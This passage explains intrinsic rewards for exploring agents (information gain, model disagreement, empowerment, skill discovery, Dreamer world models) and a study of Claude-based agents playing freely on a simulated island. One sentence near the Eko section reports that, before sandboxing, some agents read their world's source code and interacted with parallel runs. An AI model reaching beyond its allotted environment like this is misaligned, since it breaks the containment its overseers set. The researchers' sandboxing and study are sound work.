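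A coin has only one unknown number, so the calculation takes one line, but a neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can compute exact beliefs about all of them. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, approximates these beliefs with a mean and a variance for each weight and treats the weights as independent. Keeping a variance as well as a mean roughly doubles the numbers to store, and assuming independence loses any information about how the weights depend on one another.

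A Bayesian agent can also become certain of something false. Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the agent's model assumes that each flip is independent of the last. After 100 flips its beliefs match those in the table, and the expected gain from another flip is 0.005 nats. The agent leaves, although it could have predicted every later flip by remembering a single one.

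### Disagreement among models

A cheaper approximation is to train several world models and see where they disagree. Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed this in 2019, and Plan2Explore, an agent from 2020, uses this form of the bonus:

r_int = (1/d) · Σᵢ Var_k[ f_k(s, a)ᵢ ]

Each model *f_k* predicts a list of *d* numbers that describe the next state. The formula takes the variance of the models' predictions for each number, then averages the variances. If five models give heads probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08. After enough flips, they all predict about 0.5, and the variance is close to zero even though each is still wrong about individual flips.

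Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX), also from 2019, compares the models' whole forecasts:

r_int = H( average of p_k ) − average of H( p_k )

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a forecast. If one model is sure of heads and another is sure of tails, their average forecast is fifty-fifty, and the bonus is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 nats. If both models say fifty-fifty, the average forecast is the same, but the bonus is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. The bonus is the expected information gain about which model is right.

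Another advantage of disagreement over prediction error is that the agent can calculate it before acting, because the formula doesn't need the real outcome. The agent can therefore plan a route to somewhere uncertain instead of finding surprises by chance.

One drawback is having to train and run several models. The models may also agree on a wrong answer, because they usually train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. If every blue door so far has opened when pushed, all five models may predict that the next blue door will open. The variance is then near zero, so the agent has no reason to try the one that is locked. A prediction-error bonus would reward the agent for finding the locked door but couldn't guide the agent to it.

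### A model of one's own errors

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, gave an agent a second network to predict how wrong its world model would be. This "self-model" takes the current view and a possible action and gives a probability p_i(*c*) that the world model's error will be *c* at each of the next *T* steps. The agent adds up the expected errors and favours actions with a high total:

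σ(a) = Σᵢ Σ_c c · p_i(c), and π(a) ∝ exp( κ · σ(a) )

A larger constant κ makes the agent choose the highest-scoring actions more consistently.

The agent explored a simulated room ten metres square, with one or two objects that it could push or turn from up to two metres away. At first it mostly moved around, and its prediction error fell as it learned how its movements changed its view. The error then rose again because the agent had started to push and turn the objects, whose motion is harder to predict. An object was within reach in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random.

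The extra practice improved what the agent learned. A simple classifier using features from the agent's networks correctly identified which of sixteen shapes an object had 28.5% of the time, against 12.3% with features from the random agent. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent also learned to bring the objects together, and the classifier's accuracy rose to 39.7%. The agent whose self-model predicted only 5 steps ahead never learned to do this.

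This is good evidence that seeking out errors can produce useful experience, but it doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem. An agent that predicts its own errors and seeks them out will find the noisy television faster. The simulated room had a similar problem. The world model had to work out which force the agent had applied, but when the agent pressed an object straight into the floor, the object stayed still however hard the push, so its motion didn't reveal the force. Haber and colleagues tried predicting in filtered features, as Pathak's group had, but found it unclear whether this fully resolved the problem. They suggested adding learning progress.

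### Subtracting the noise

An agent can also use a network that predicts errors to identify which errors to ignore. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested an agent that estimates the irreducible noise and discounts it. In a small grid world with several rooms, one action turned on a television that filled about half of the agent's view with random numbers. Without the television, this agent explored about as well as one with a plain prediction-error bonus. Adding the television only slightly reduced its exploration, but the agent with the plain bonus visited far fewer places.

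*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives a similar bonus from a broader goal, which is to reward the total fall in the model's error over everything the agent has visited so far. The total includes old places because training on a new place can make the model worse at an old one. Calculating this at every step would mean rerunning the model on the agent's whole history. But if the rewards are added up over a full training run without discounting, most of the terms cancel. For example, if the error on one transition goes from 5 to 4 to 2 to 1, the separate falls of 1, 2 and 1 add up to 4, which is the error at the visit minus the error at the end.

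The agent can't know what the error will be at the end of training, so another network, the critic φ, estimates it:

r_int = e_t(s, a) − φ(s, a)

The critic learns to predict the error that remains just after each update of the world model. For a television, the current error and the critic's estimate are soon about equal, so the bonus disappears. Setting φ to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error bonus, and setting it to the latest error after the update gives one-step learning progress. Unlike one-step progress, the critic averages over many visits and can apply what it learns in one place to similar places. Its task is also easier than the world model's, since it only has to predict the size of the error.

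To test the bonus, Bhaskara and Wang built a 30-by-30 grid of squares. Each square in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while squares in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the random side. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the 450 learnable squares, averaged over five runs. A model that has learned nothing has an error of about 7.

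| Bonus | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network, fed the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network, fed the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
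| Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The neural critic's error was 16% lower than that of the best rival, the random-network bonus which received the agent's position as input. It also got the error below 3 sooner, by step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for that rival and 34,400 for learning progress. The random-network bonus failed when it received the random pattern, because each pattern was new. Random Network Distillation avoids having to predict random outcomes, but it still rewards unfamiliar observations for as long as they keep appearing.

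Random moves beat four of the five rival bonuses, but the grid made this easier. It has no walls, so an agent that moves at random will usually drift into the learnable half. It would do much worse in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang say that the visit-count agent did poorly because it wasted too much time on random squares, but it spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random agent did and still ended with more than twice the error. The lookup-table critic spent only 32% of its late steps in that half and came second among the methods that weren't told the noise level. Something other than the share of time in the learnable half must matter, perhaps the order of the visits, since the model trained only on the latest square at each step.

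The noise estimate can also be wrong. The critic estimates noise only from the world model's current errors, so if the model learns something slowly, the critic may count the remaining error as noise and remove the bonus too soon. The experiment also left out ensembles, because they need several world models, and used only one small grid. The world model predicted what each square shows, with no action involved, so better curiosity gave it a more accurate map of the grid but didn't teach it the consequences of actions.

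### Surprises that repeat each other

An agent that plans its exploration can count the same uncertainty many times. Suppose its models disagree about what lies beyond one junction. Under Plan2Explore, an imagined route that stays at the junction for fifteen steps earns the full bonus at each step, although the first visit might resolve the disagreement.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, address this with Conditional Information Gain. They start from a standard identity for the information gain of a whole route:

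I(w; s₁…s_T | D) = Σ_t I(w; s_t | s₁…s_{t−1}, D)

Each step counts only for what it would add to the agent's past experience *D* and to the earlier steps of the same route. To approximate this they use five models. For each step *t* of an imagined route, δ_k^(t) is the difference between model *k*'s prediction and the average prediction. Then they compare every pair of steps:

K_jt = (1/5) · Σ_k δ_k^(j) · δ_k^(t)

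When *j* and *t* are the same step, this is the total disagreement there. When they are different steps, it measures how far the models disagree in the same way at both. The bonus is:

r_t = log( K_tt + σ²d − overlap with earlier steps )

The noise term σ²*d* comes from the models' average error on past data. For a two-step route, the overlap at the second step is K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + σ²*d*). With a disagreement of 1 at both steps and a noise term of 0.1, the second step earns log 1.1, or about 0.10, if the disagreements are unrelated (K₁₂ = 0), but log 0.19, or about −1.66, if they are identical (K₁₂ = 1). The agent therefore does better to plan a route past two different things it can still learn about.

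Five models can distinguish at most five hypotheses, so they can provide at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, of information, and one observation can provide all of it. Joseph and colleagues avoid this limit by comparing only the overall overlap between steps and discarding finer detail about which features the models disagree on. The bonus then no longer has a guaranteed relation to the true information gain. Without this compromise, a simulated four-legged robot in their tests soon stopped finding new parts of its maze. Removing the overlap term slowed the robot's progress, while the noise term made no clear difference by itself.

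Joseph and colleagues compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs of each and no task reward. All the agents used DreamerV2, which learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences, in this case of fifteen steps. Six tasks were grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles, scored by how often the agent happened to solve them. The others used the four-legged robot or a robot arm and were scored by how much of the environment the agent explored. Five of the twelve tasks included a version of the noisy television, such as a floor that changed colour whenever the agent used the "drop" action.

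In a chain of seven rooms without a television, Conditional Information Gain solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. Both used the same kind of ensemble, so the difference is good evidence for Conditional Information Gain's new bonus. In the three grid worlds with a television, only these two agents kept solving the tasks, and Conditional Information Gain did better in each. The success rates of the random-network bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module fell to almost zero. Across all twelve tasks, Conditional Information Gain had an estimated chance above 79% of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task.

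The paper's claim that the method "outperforms or matches" earlier ones is a little too strong. In the grid world with the most obstacles and no television, a bonus for spreading visits widely led to about twice as many successes as the paper's method. On a table with a drawer, a window, two buttons and a block, agents using either Plan2Explore or the random-network bonus tried everything sooner. On a button puzzle with a television, the product of two older bonuses did best, which Joseph and colleagues can't explain. Their method took about 10% longer to run than Plan2Explore. Part of its computation grows with the cube of the route's length, so going from 15 steps to 300 would multiply that part by 8,000.

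### Learnable but useless

All these remedies are meant to keep the agent away from things it can't learn, but they don't measure whether what it can learn is useful. In the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid, for example, the fixed patterns come from random pixels and have no use beyond the test. Information gain has the same limitation. A printed page of a thousand random digits holds about 2,300 nats for an agent that can memorise it, while finding out whether a switch controls the lights yields at most 0.69, so an agent rewarded only for information would have good reason to start with the page.

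## Rewards for control, and agents that set their own goals

An agent rewarded for control would choose the light switch over the page of random digits, because it can turn the light on and off but can't change the digits.

### Counting the options

The standard measure of control is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They borrowed it from the theory of communication, in which the capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry per use. They treated the environment as such a line. The agent's action is the message sent, and the state that follows is the message received:

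E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

The first entropy H measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the action is known. Their difference is the mutual information between action and outcome. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(*a*) over the available actions. This distribution is used only for the measurement. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that it differs from how an empowerment-driven agent chooses its actions.

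Suppose an agent in a grid can move north, south, east or west. Its empowerment over a single step, in bits, depends on the square:

| Square | Variety of outcomes | Left to chance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Ice that obeys half the time | 2 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| Ice that ignores the agent | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On open floor, four moves lead to four squares, and log₂ 4 = 2. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. The agent gets this figure by choosing its moves so that each outcome is equally likely. If it picked the four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time and the figure would be 1.5. On the worst ice, the probability of each outcome is the same whichever move the agent picks, so knowing the move doesn't help predict where the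 agent will end up. The third row is for ice where the chosen move works half the time and otherwise becomes one of the other three.

The 2005 definition also covers sequences of *n* actions, fixed in advance, and the state they lead to. Two moves can end on nine different squares from open floor (3.17 bits) but only six from the corner (2.58 bits). Longer sequences capture the agent's options better, but there are about a million possible sequences of ten moves. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and most researchers approximate it.

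### Why control does not wear out

A novelty bonus falls with each visit, and information gain falls as the agent learns. Empowerment depends on what the agent can do in a place, so the agent still gets 2 bits on its thousandth visit to open floor. It gets nothing from the random television in the noisy-TV problem, because the button doesn't determine the picture. But a remote control that reliably selects one of thirty channels gives it log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, at every press, so an agent rewarded only for empowerment could keep changing channels indefinitely.

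A dead agent has no options, so its empowerment is zero. Over a single step, falling into lava counts as an outcome like any other, so a square beside lava can still have the full 2 bits. The agent avoids lava because falling in would leave it with no empowerment afterwards. For the same reason, an agent that plans far enough ahead will avoid a cell that locks behind it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links this to learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none.

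The agent estimates its control from its world model, which may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) therefore separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the agent has never touched a lever, its model may predict the same outcome whether or not it pulls the lever, in which case the lever adds 0 bits to its subjective empowerment. Exploring can raise subjective empowerment, but an agent rewarded only for the control it already knows about has little reason to explore.

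### Lava, ice and walls

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment in a small grid world. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in the upper right corner, behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. Entering the lava ends the attempt. If the agent gets past the bottleneck, it can reach a larger area by a short route across ice, where it slips at random, or by a longer route on solid floor.

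Their first agent kept a table of how often each action had led from one state to another, and used it to plan. It ran five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps each time. It discovered the most states when rewarded for information gain, but it often died because it kept going back to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava.

With empowerment, the agent never died, because it never left its starting state. The set-up probably explains this. The agent's three actions have three different results even when it faces a wall, since stepping forward changes nothing and each turn gives it a different heading. Every state with predictable results therefore has the same one-step empowerment, 1.58 bits. A state the agent has never tried has zero empowerment, because the untrained model predicts the same random result for every action there.

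Adding the two rewards together worked better than using either one alone. The combined agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It earned a reward for learning on unfamiliar floor and more reward for control as its predictions improved, but it never earned the control reward on ice.

Mantiuk and colleagues then used DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own description of the world from images. With empowerment alone, this agent explored the whole starting room but still didn't get through the bottleneck, and combining the rewards helped less than before. They also trained it in four simpler kinds of world, which were either harmful or harmless and either fixed or randomly changing. After training on intrinsic rewards alone, the agent had to reach goals in new layouts, where it received only task reward. Novelty and information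 gain prepared it better for the fixed worlds, and empowerment for the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as the best single reward.

In the fixed worlds, the empowerment agent settled into a "comfort zone" away from walls and lava. In the random worlds, it had to keep moving to preserve its options, so it saw more. The novelty agent's description of the world kept changing as it learned. This made familiar places look new, so the agent could earn its bonus without going anywhere.

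The information-gain agent got stuck watching walls that moved at random. Mantiuk and colleagues present this as a gap between theory and practice, but their formula for this agent makes it likely. It compares what the model predicted about the next state with what the model concluded after seeing it:

r_int = D_KL[ p(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ p(z′ | z, a) ]

Here *z* is the model's description of the state and *o′* is the new observation. This measures how much the agent learned about where the wall went, rather than about how walls behave. If the wall moves at random, the agent learns a lot about its position every time. The result is therefore evidence against this shortcut, but not against information gain as the previous section defined it.

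Mantiuk and colleagues argue that learning and control reinforce each other. With a better model, the agent can tell where it has control, and with more control, it can reach places where it can improve the model. A child who learns to walk can explore the next room, and wanting to explore it is a reason to learn to walk. The combined agent in the first experiment behaved this way. The comparison with DreamerV3 is weaker evidence, because the two agents differed in how they learned and computed rewards as well as in how they represented the world.

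### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Empowerment measures the options an agent has with its existing actions. An agent can also give itself more options by learning new skills. The best-known method comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and starts with a fixed number of skills that have labels but no content. At the start of each episode the agent draws a label *z* at random and acts on it until the end. A classifier *q* looks at each state and guesses which skill the agent is using. The agent's reward is:

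r_int = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With four skills, p(*z*) is 1/4. If the classifier is certain and right, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives all four skills equal probability, the reward is zero. The agent and the classifier both do better when each skill leads somewhere different. Suppose one skill happens to drift left a little more than the others. The classifier begins to associate the left side with that skill, so the skill earns more reward for going further left, and the agent learns to do so.

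The classifier is given states but not actions because an action that changes nothing shouldn't count as a skill. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup, where an observer can't tell how hard the arm grips unless the cup moves. They also reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. For the classifier to recognise a skill that takes random steps, the skill needs its own region of states, well away from the others. In a grid with two skills, the best solution gives each skill half of the squares and makes the border between them as short as possible. In a building, that border would tend to fall at a doorway.

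This reward raises the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On two classic control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some of the learned skills solved the task. When a second policy learned to choose one of these skills every 100 steps, the ant could visit five points in order for a reward at each one. Standard methods and the information-gain agent VIME did poorly on this task.

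Rewarding diversity alone didn't work best for the ant, however. It did better when the researchers let the classifier see only the position of the ant's centre of mass, which built in the assumption that moving around mattered more than waving its legs. Without such a hint, falling over is as good a skill as running, provided that the classifier can recognise it. And when Eysenbach and colleagues showed that starting from a learned skill speeds up later training, they didn't count the steps spent learning the skills. That is fair when practice uses few resources, as in a simulator, but not on a robot that wears out.

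### Choosing what to practise

The agent in *Diversity is All You Need* draws all its skills equally often rather than choosing which to practise. Eysenbach and colleagues designed it this way because an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to draw each skill and soon used only a handful. The skills that were already distinctive got most of the practice. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) returned to the problem with an agent that adjusts its choice of skill after each attempt.

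An agent that sets its own goals goes a step further. A numbered skill can turn out to be anything, but a goal describes a result, such as "two blocks stacked". The policy receives the goal *g* together with the state, and the agent rewards itself when the result matches. Researchers call such agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". One way to choose goals is to apply learning progress to success rates:

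progress(g) = | recent success rate(g) − earlier success rate(g) |

If the agent has gone from stacking two blocks 20% of the time to 60%, that goal scores 0.4, the increase in its success rate. Walking to the blocks always works and stacking ten never does, so both goals score 0. The agent practises with two blocks until it stops improving, and by then it may be ready to learn to stack three. It also learns from failures. If it tries to build a tower and ends up with a row of blocks, it has an example of how to make a row.

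Someone still has to decide what can count as a goal. If the agent describes results only by the positions of blocks, it will never set itself the goal of making a noise. Language models loosen this restriction because they can describe almost any goal. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game *Minecraft*, used a language model to propose its next task and stored the programs that worked for reuse, but its designers still had to write the prompt instructing the model to propose tasks.

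### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put a language model on a simulated island without giving it a task. Their agent, Eko, is the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and some files for its notes. It receives text listing objects and their positions, and acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. New cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force, but this isn't in the instructions.

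The researchers, most of them at MIT, ran thirteen copies of the assistant for thirty hours each. Software opened each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever the assistant stopped, told it to carry on with whatever it wanted. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the assistant's context, but kept the assistant's files. The agents climbed, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and ran experiments on throwing. One drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions.

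Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents and thirteen fresh copies one hour on each of four tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; most 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; most 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
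| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two reached only 4 blocks | About the same, all above 4 blocks |

The model's weights stayed the same, so the two groups differed only in the text in their files. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that knowledge a language model already had can be mistaken for something it learned. Here the fresh copies had the same prior knowledge as the model, so that knowledge can't explain any difference between the groups.

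To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and ran the agent five more times on each task. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock makes cubes. Without those notes, it built an average of two five-block towers instead of six, because the original twelve cubes are only enough for two. Its other scores didn't change. Agent 1 had learned to throw in mid-jump. Without the notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects there in the test that allowed climbing, apparently because it went back to carrying them.

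Some notes did harm. Agent 7 had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping raised it by only about two centimetres, and concluded that "climbing is a dead end". It never stood on a platform in thirty hours, although the other agents regularly jumped onto them. It had turned one bad observation into a rule, and by following the rule it avoided every situation that could have shown the rule was wrong.

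Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which works because a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's speed. One reasoned that a throw made while falling wouldn't go as high, tried it, and was right. The researchers hadn't known that their island allowed this effect, which an AI coding tool had added when it wrote the island's code.

### Whose curiosity?

Eko receives no intrinsic reward, so its curiosity does not come from the formulas above. Part of it might come from the prompt, which included a file called SOUL.md that described each agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is some evidence that the agents' curiosity does not depend on the file, but they still had a template for their notes, which they read every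 hour. It included instructions to mark what they had verified and to say what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, so the agents were still being told to experiment, though not to play.

The choice of model seems to matter more than the persona. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, all with the full prompt, did a much narrower range of things than Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's training presumably leads it to build sundials and bowling alleys, since it included a vast amount of text by people who like such things.

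Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*. She thinks the models may be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it. Cloos went further in ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, saying that the improvement on later tasks is causal evidence that Eko's play shares some mechanisms with play in people and animals. The deletion tests show that the notes caused the improvement, but not that the notes had to come from play, because no group of agents spent the thirty hours on assigned tasks. Agents told to build towers for that long might have learned as much about the rock, or more.

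The researchers also had to confine each agent to a sandbox, because in early runs without one, some agents read the source code that defined their world, and others came across parallel runs and began to interact with them.

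## How exploration builds a world model

Eko kept what it learned in text files, but most curious agents keep it in the weights of a neural network. The second of the four claims was that this gives them a world model they can reuse for tasks they weren't given while exploring. Researchers test the claim by letting an agent explore without a task, then giving it one and measuring how much the model helps.

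An agent of this kind repeats a loop:

1. It acts in the environment and stores what it observed and did.
2. It compresses each observation into a short description, the latent state.
3. It trains the world model to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.
4. Starting from stored moments, it uses the model to imagine what would follow from various actions.
5. It scores the imagined sequences with an intrinsic reward and trains its exploring policy to score higher.
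6. It acts with the new policy, adds the results to its store and starts again.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues built Plan2Explore around this loop in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). More recent agents often use the loop with DreamerV3's world model, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

### From images to latent states

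A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and few of them affect what happens next. DreamerV3 learns to describe images more briefly and makes its predictions about the descriptions. Three networks do most of the work:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The first network updates a memory *h* with the latest description and action. The encoder, *q*, combines that memory with the new image *x_t* to produce the description *z_t*. The predictor, *p*, predicts the description from the memory alone. (The sign ~ means that the agent samples from the probabilities the network gives.) If the agent has just pushed the left door in the corridor, the predictor should describe the food room before the encoder receives an image of it. Other networks use *h* and *z* to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode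 will continue.

All these networks train together to minimise one total:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred is the error in the reconstructed image and in the predictions of reward and continuation. The other two terms measure the divergence between the encoder's description and the predictor's guess. L_dyn moves the guess towards the description. L_rep, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the description towards the guess and so makes the descriptions easier to predict. If the encoder described every image in the same way, the descriptions would be trivial to predict, but the images would be impossible to reconstruct and L_pred would be large. To further guard against this, training ignores either divergence once it falls below 1 nat.

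Hafner and colleagues gave a trained model five frames of unfamiliar video from a maze or a four-legged robot, along with the actions that followed. The model generated the next 45 frames from these inputs.

### Practising in imagination

The agent still has to learn what to do. An actor network picks actions, and a critic network estimates the return that will follow. Both learn mainly from imagined sequences of 16 steps, each of which starts from a moment in the agent's real experience. The critic's target is:

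R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [ (1 − λ) · v_t + λ · R_{t+1} ]

Here *r_t* is the predicted reward, *c_t* is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and *v_t* is the critic's estimate. The constant λ sets how much the target relies on imagined rewards instead of that estimate. The agent imagines only 16 steps, so at the last one the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards. Those rewards matter because γ is 0.997, which means a reward 231 steps ahead still has half its value.

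When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it takes the action its actor network outputs, without looking ahead. If the designer moved the reward from food to water, the agent would keep going left, like a model-free agent, until its actor had retrained. However, the actor could retrain entirely on experience simulated by the world model, without the agent going through either door again. The agent does use predicted consequences, as the third claim requires, but it uses them to train the actor, before it has to choose.

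DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. As far as its designers know, it was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Scientific American (2025) reported that DreamerV3 takes about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. The agent trained on the task reward and a small bonus for acting unpredictably, with no curiosity bonus.

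Its successor, Dreamer 4, doesn't need to explore. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents it as the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from recorded data. An agent can therefore learn a useful world model from someone else's experience when good recordings exist, and curiosity is presumably most useful when there are no recordings.

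### Planning to find something new

Plan2Explore keeps the imagined sequences but replaces the task reward with a measure of novelty, the disagreement among five small models that each predict the features of the next image. The agent begins with a few random episodes and then follows the loop, training its exploration policy only on this novelty reward in imagined sequences.

Most curiosity bonuses reward novelty that the agent has already encountered. Suppose an agent opens a door, finds a strange room and earns a bonus of 4. A model-free agent raises its value estimate for opening that door and goes back. By then its world model has trained on the room, so the second visit earns only 1. The agent keeps returning to places after they have lost much of their novelty. Plan2Explore can instead imagine crossing the strange room to another door, find that its five models disagree about what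 lies beyond, and train itself to go there before it has earned any bonus for doing so.

Sekar and colleagues tested how much planning ahead matters by building an agent with the same bonus as Plan2Explore that couldn't plan to reach anything more than one step away from its stored experience. Plan2Explore did better. Because the two agents shared a bonus, this is good evidence that planning helped, although each result rests on only three training runs. Planning also depends on a decent world model. It can take the agent to the edge of what it knows, but the model's predictions beyond that edge are guesses.

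### A task that comes later

Sekar and colleagues mainly tested their agent on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to balance, walk, hop and so on. The agent saw only images and first explored without reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function, which it used to label its stored experience. It learned to predict these rewards and trained a new actor in imagination.

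They call this zero-shot because the agent takes no further steps in the environment, though it practises a great deal in imagination. It is much like telling the model-based agent in the corridor that water now earns the reward. The stored experience must include something worth rewarding, because an agent that never came across water couldn't learn to predict a reward for it.

Plan2Explore scored nearly as well as Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3 that received the task reward throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop. In another test, Plan2Explore explored for 1,000 episodes and then practised the task for 100 to 150 more. It eventually performed about as well as Dreamer on all the tasks tested this way.

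In the most telling experiment, a Dreamer agent collected experience while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. Sekar and colleagues then used that experience to train new policies in imagination for running backwards, flipping forwards and flipping backwards. These did about as badly as policies based on random exploration, even at running backwards. Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks, though the Dreamer agent remained good at running forwards. Like the agent that never opened the right door, the Dreamer agent had a model of the part of the world where it had found reward, which was of little use for tasks that rewarded something else.

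### Twenty-four rewards in the same agent

Plan2Explore's success doesn't show which kind of curiosity builds the best model. Keller and colleagues addressed this by putting 24 intrinsic rewards into the same agent, based on DreamerV3, and sorting them into three families:

| Family | Number | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Prediction error, disagreement between models or learning progress |
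| Entropy | 4 | Reaching states unlike those visited before |
| Competency | 11 | Control over outcomes, or skills that lead to recognisably different results |

"Curiosity" is narrower here than in the rest of this account. It does include the random-network bonus and Never Give Up.

The intrinsic reward trained only the exploring policy, not the world model, so an intrinsic reward could improve the model only by leading the agent to more useful experience. The second claim is about this effect. While the agent explored, a separate network learned to predict task rewards from the agent's experience, but this did not affect the world model or the exploration.

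Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learned its latent states. The first version was DreamerV3 itself, which reconstructs each image. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoder's output for the current one. Neither reconstructs anything, so they need another way to stop the encoder from giving every image the same description. Both compute the correlation *C_ij* between each feature *i* of their output and each feature *j* of the target, and minimise:

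B = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + 0.0005 · Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first sum is small when every feature correlates strongly with its own target. If the encoder gave the same output for every input, the features would not vary, so the correlations would be zero and each feature would add 1 to the total. The second sum penalizes features that carry the same information.

### From walking to crafting

The agents explored 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite for a million steps each, using readings from the body's sensors instead of images. Without further practice, many of them matched an agent trained on the task reward.

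The agents did much worse in Craftax Classic, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. After exploring it from images for five million steps, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Simple prediction error was among the strongest rewards in this test, but many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks no longer did.

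Images alone probably don't explain the drop. Agents with curiosity or entropy rewards coped well with images in another test, where they explored as a simulated two-legged walker and then had to stand, walk and run. Keller and colleagues attribute the drop to the structure of Craftax, where making a stone pickaxe depends on a long sequence of earlier steps. Physics also helps a model less in Craftax, because one action can stand for a whole operation such as making a tool.

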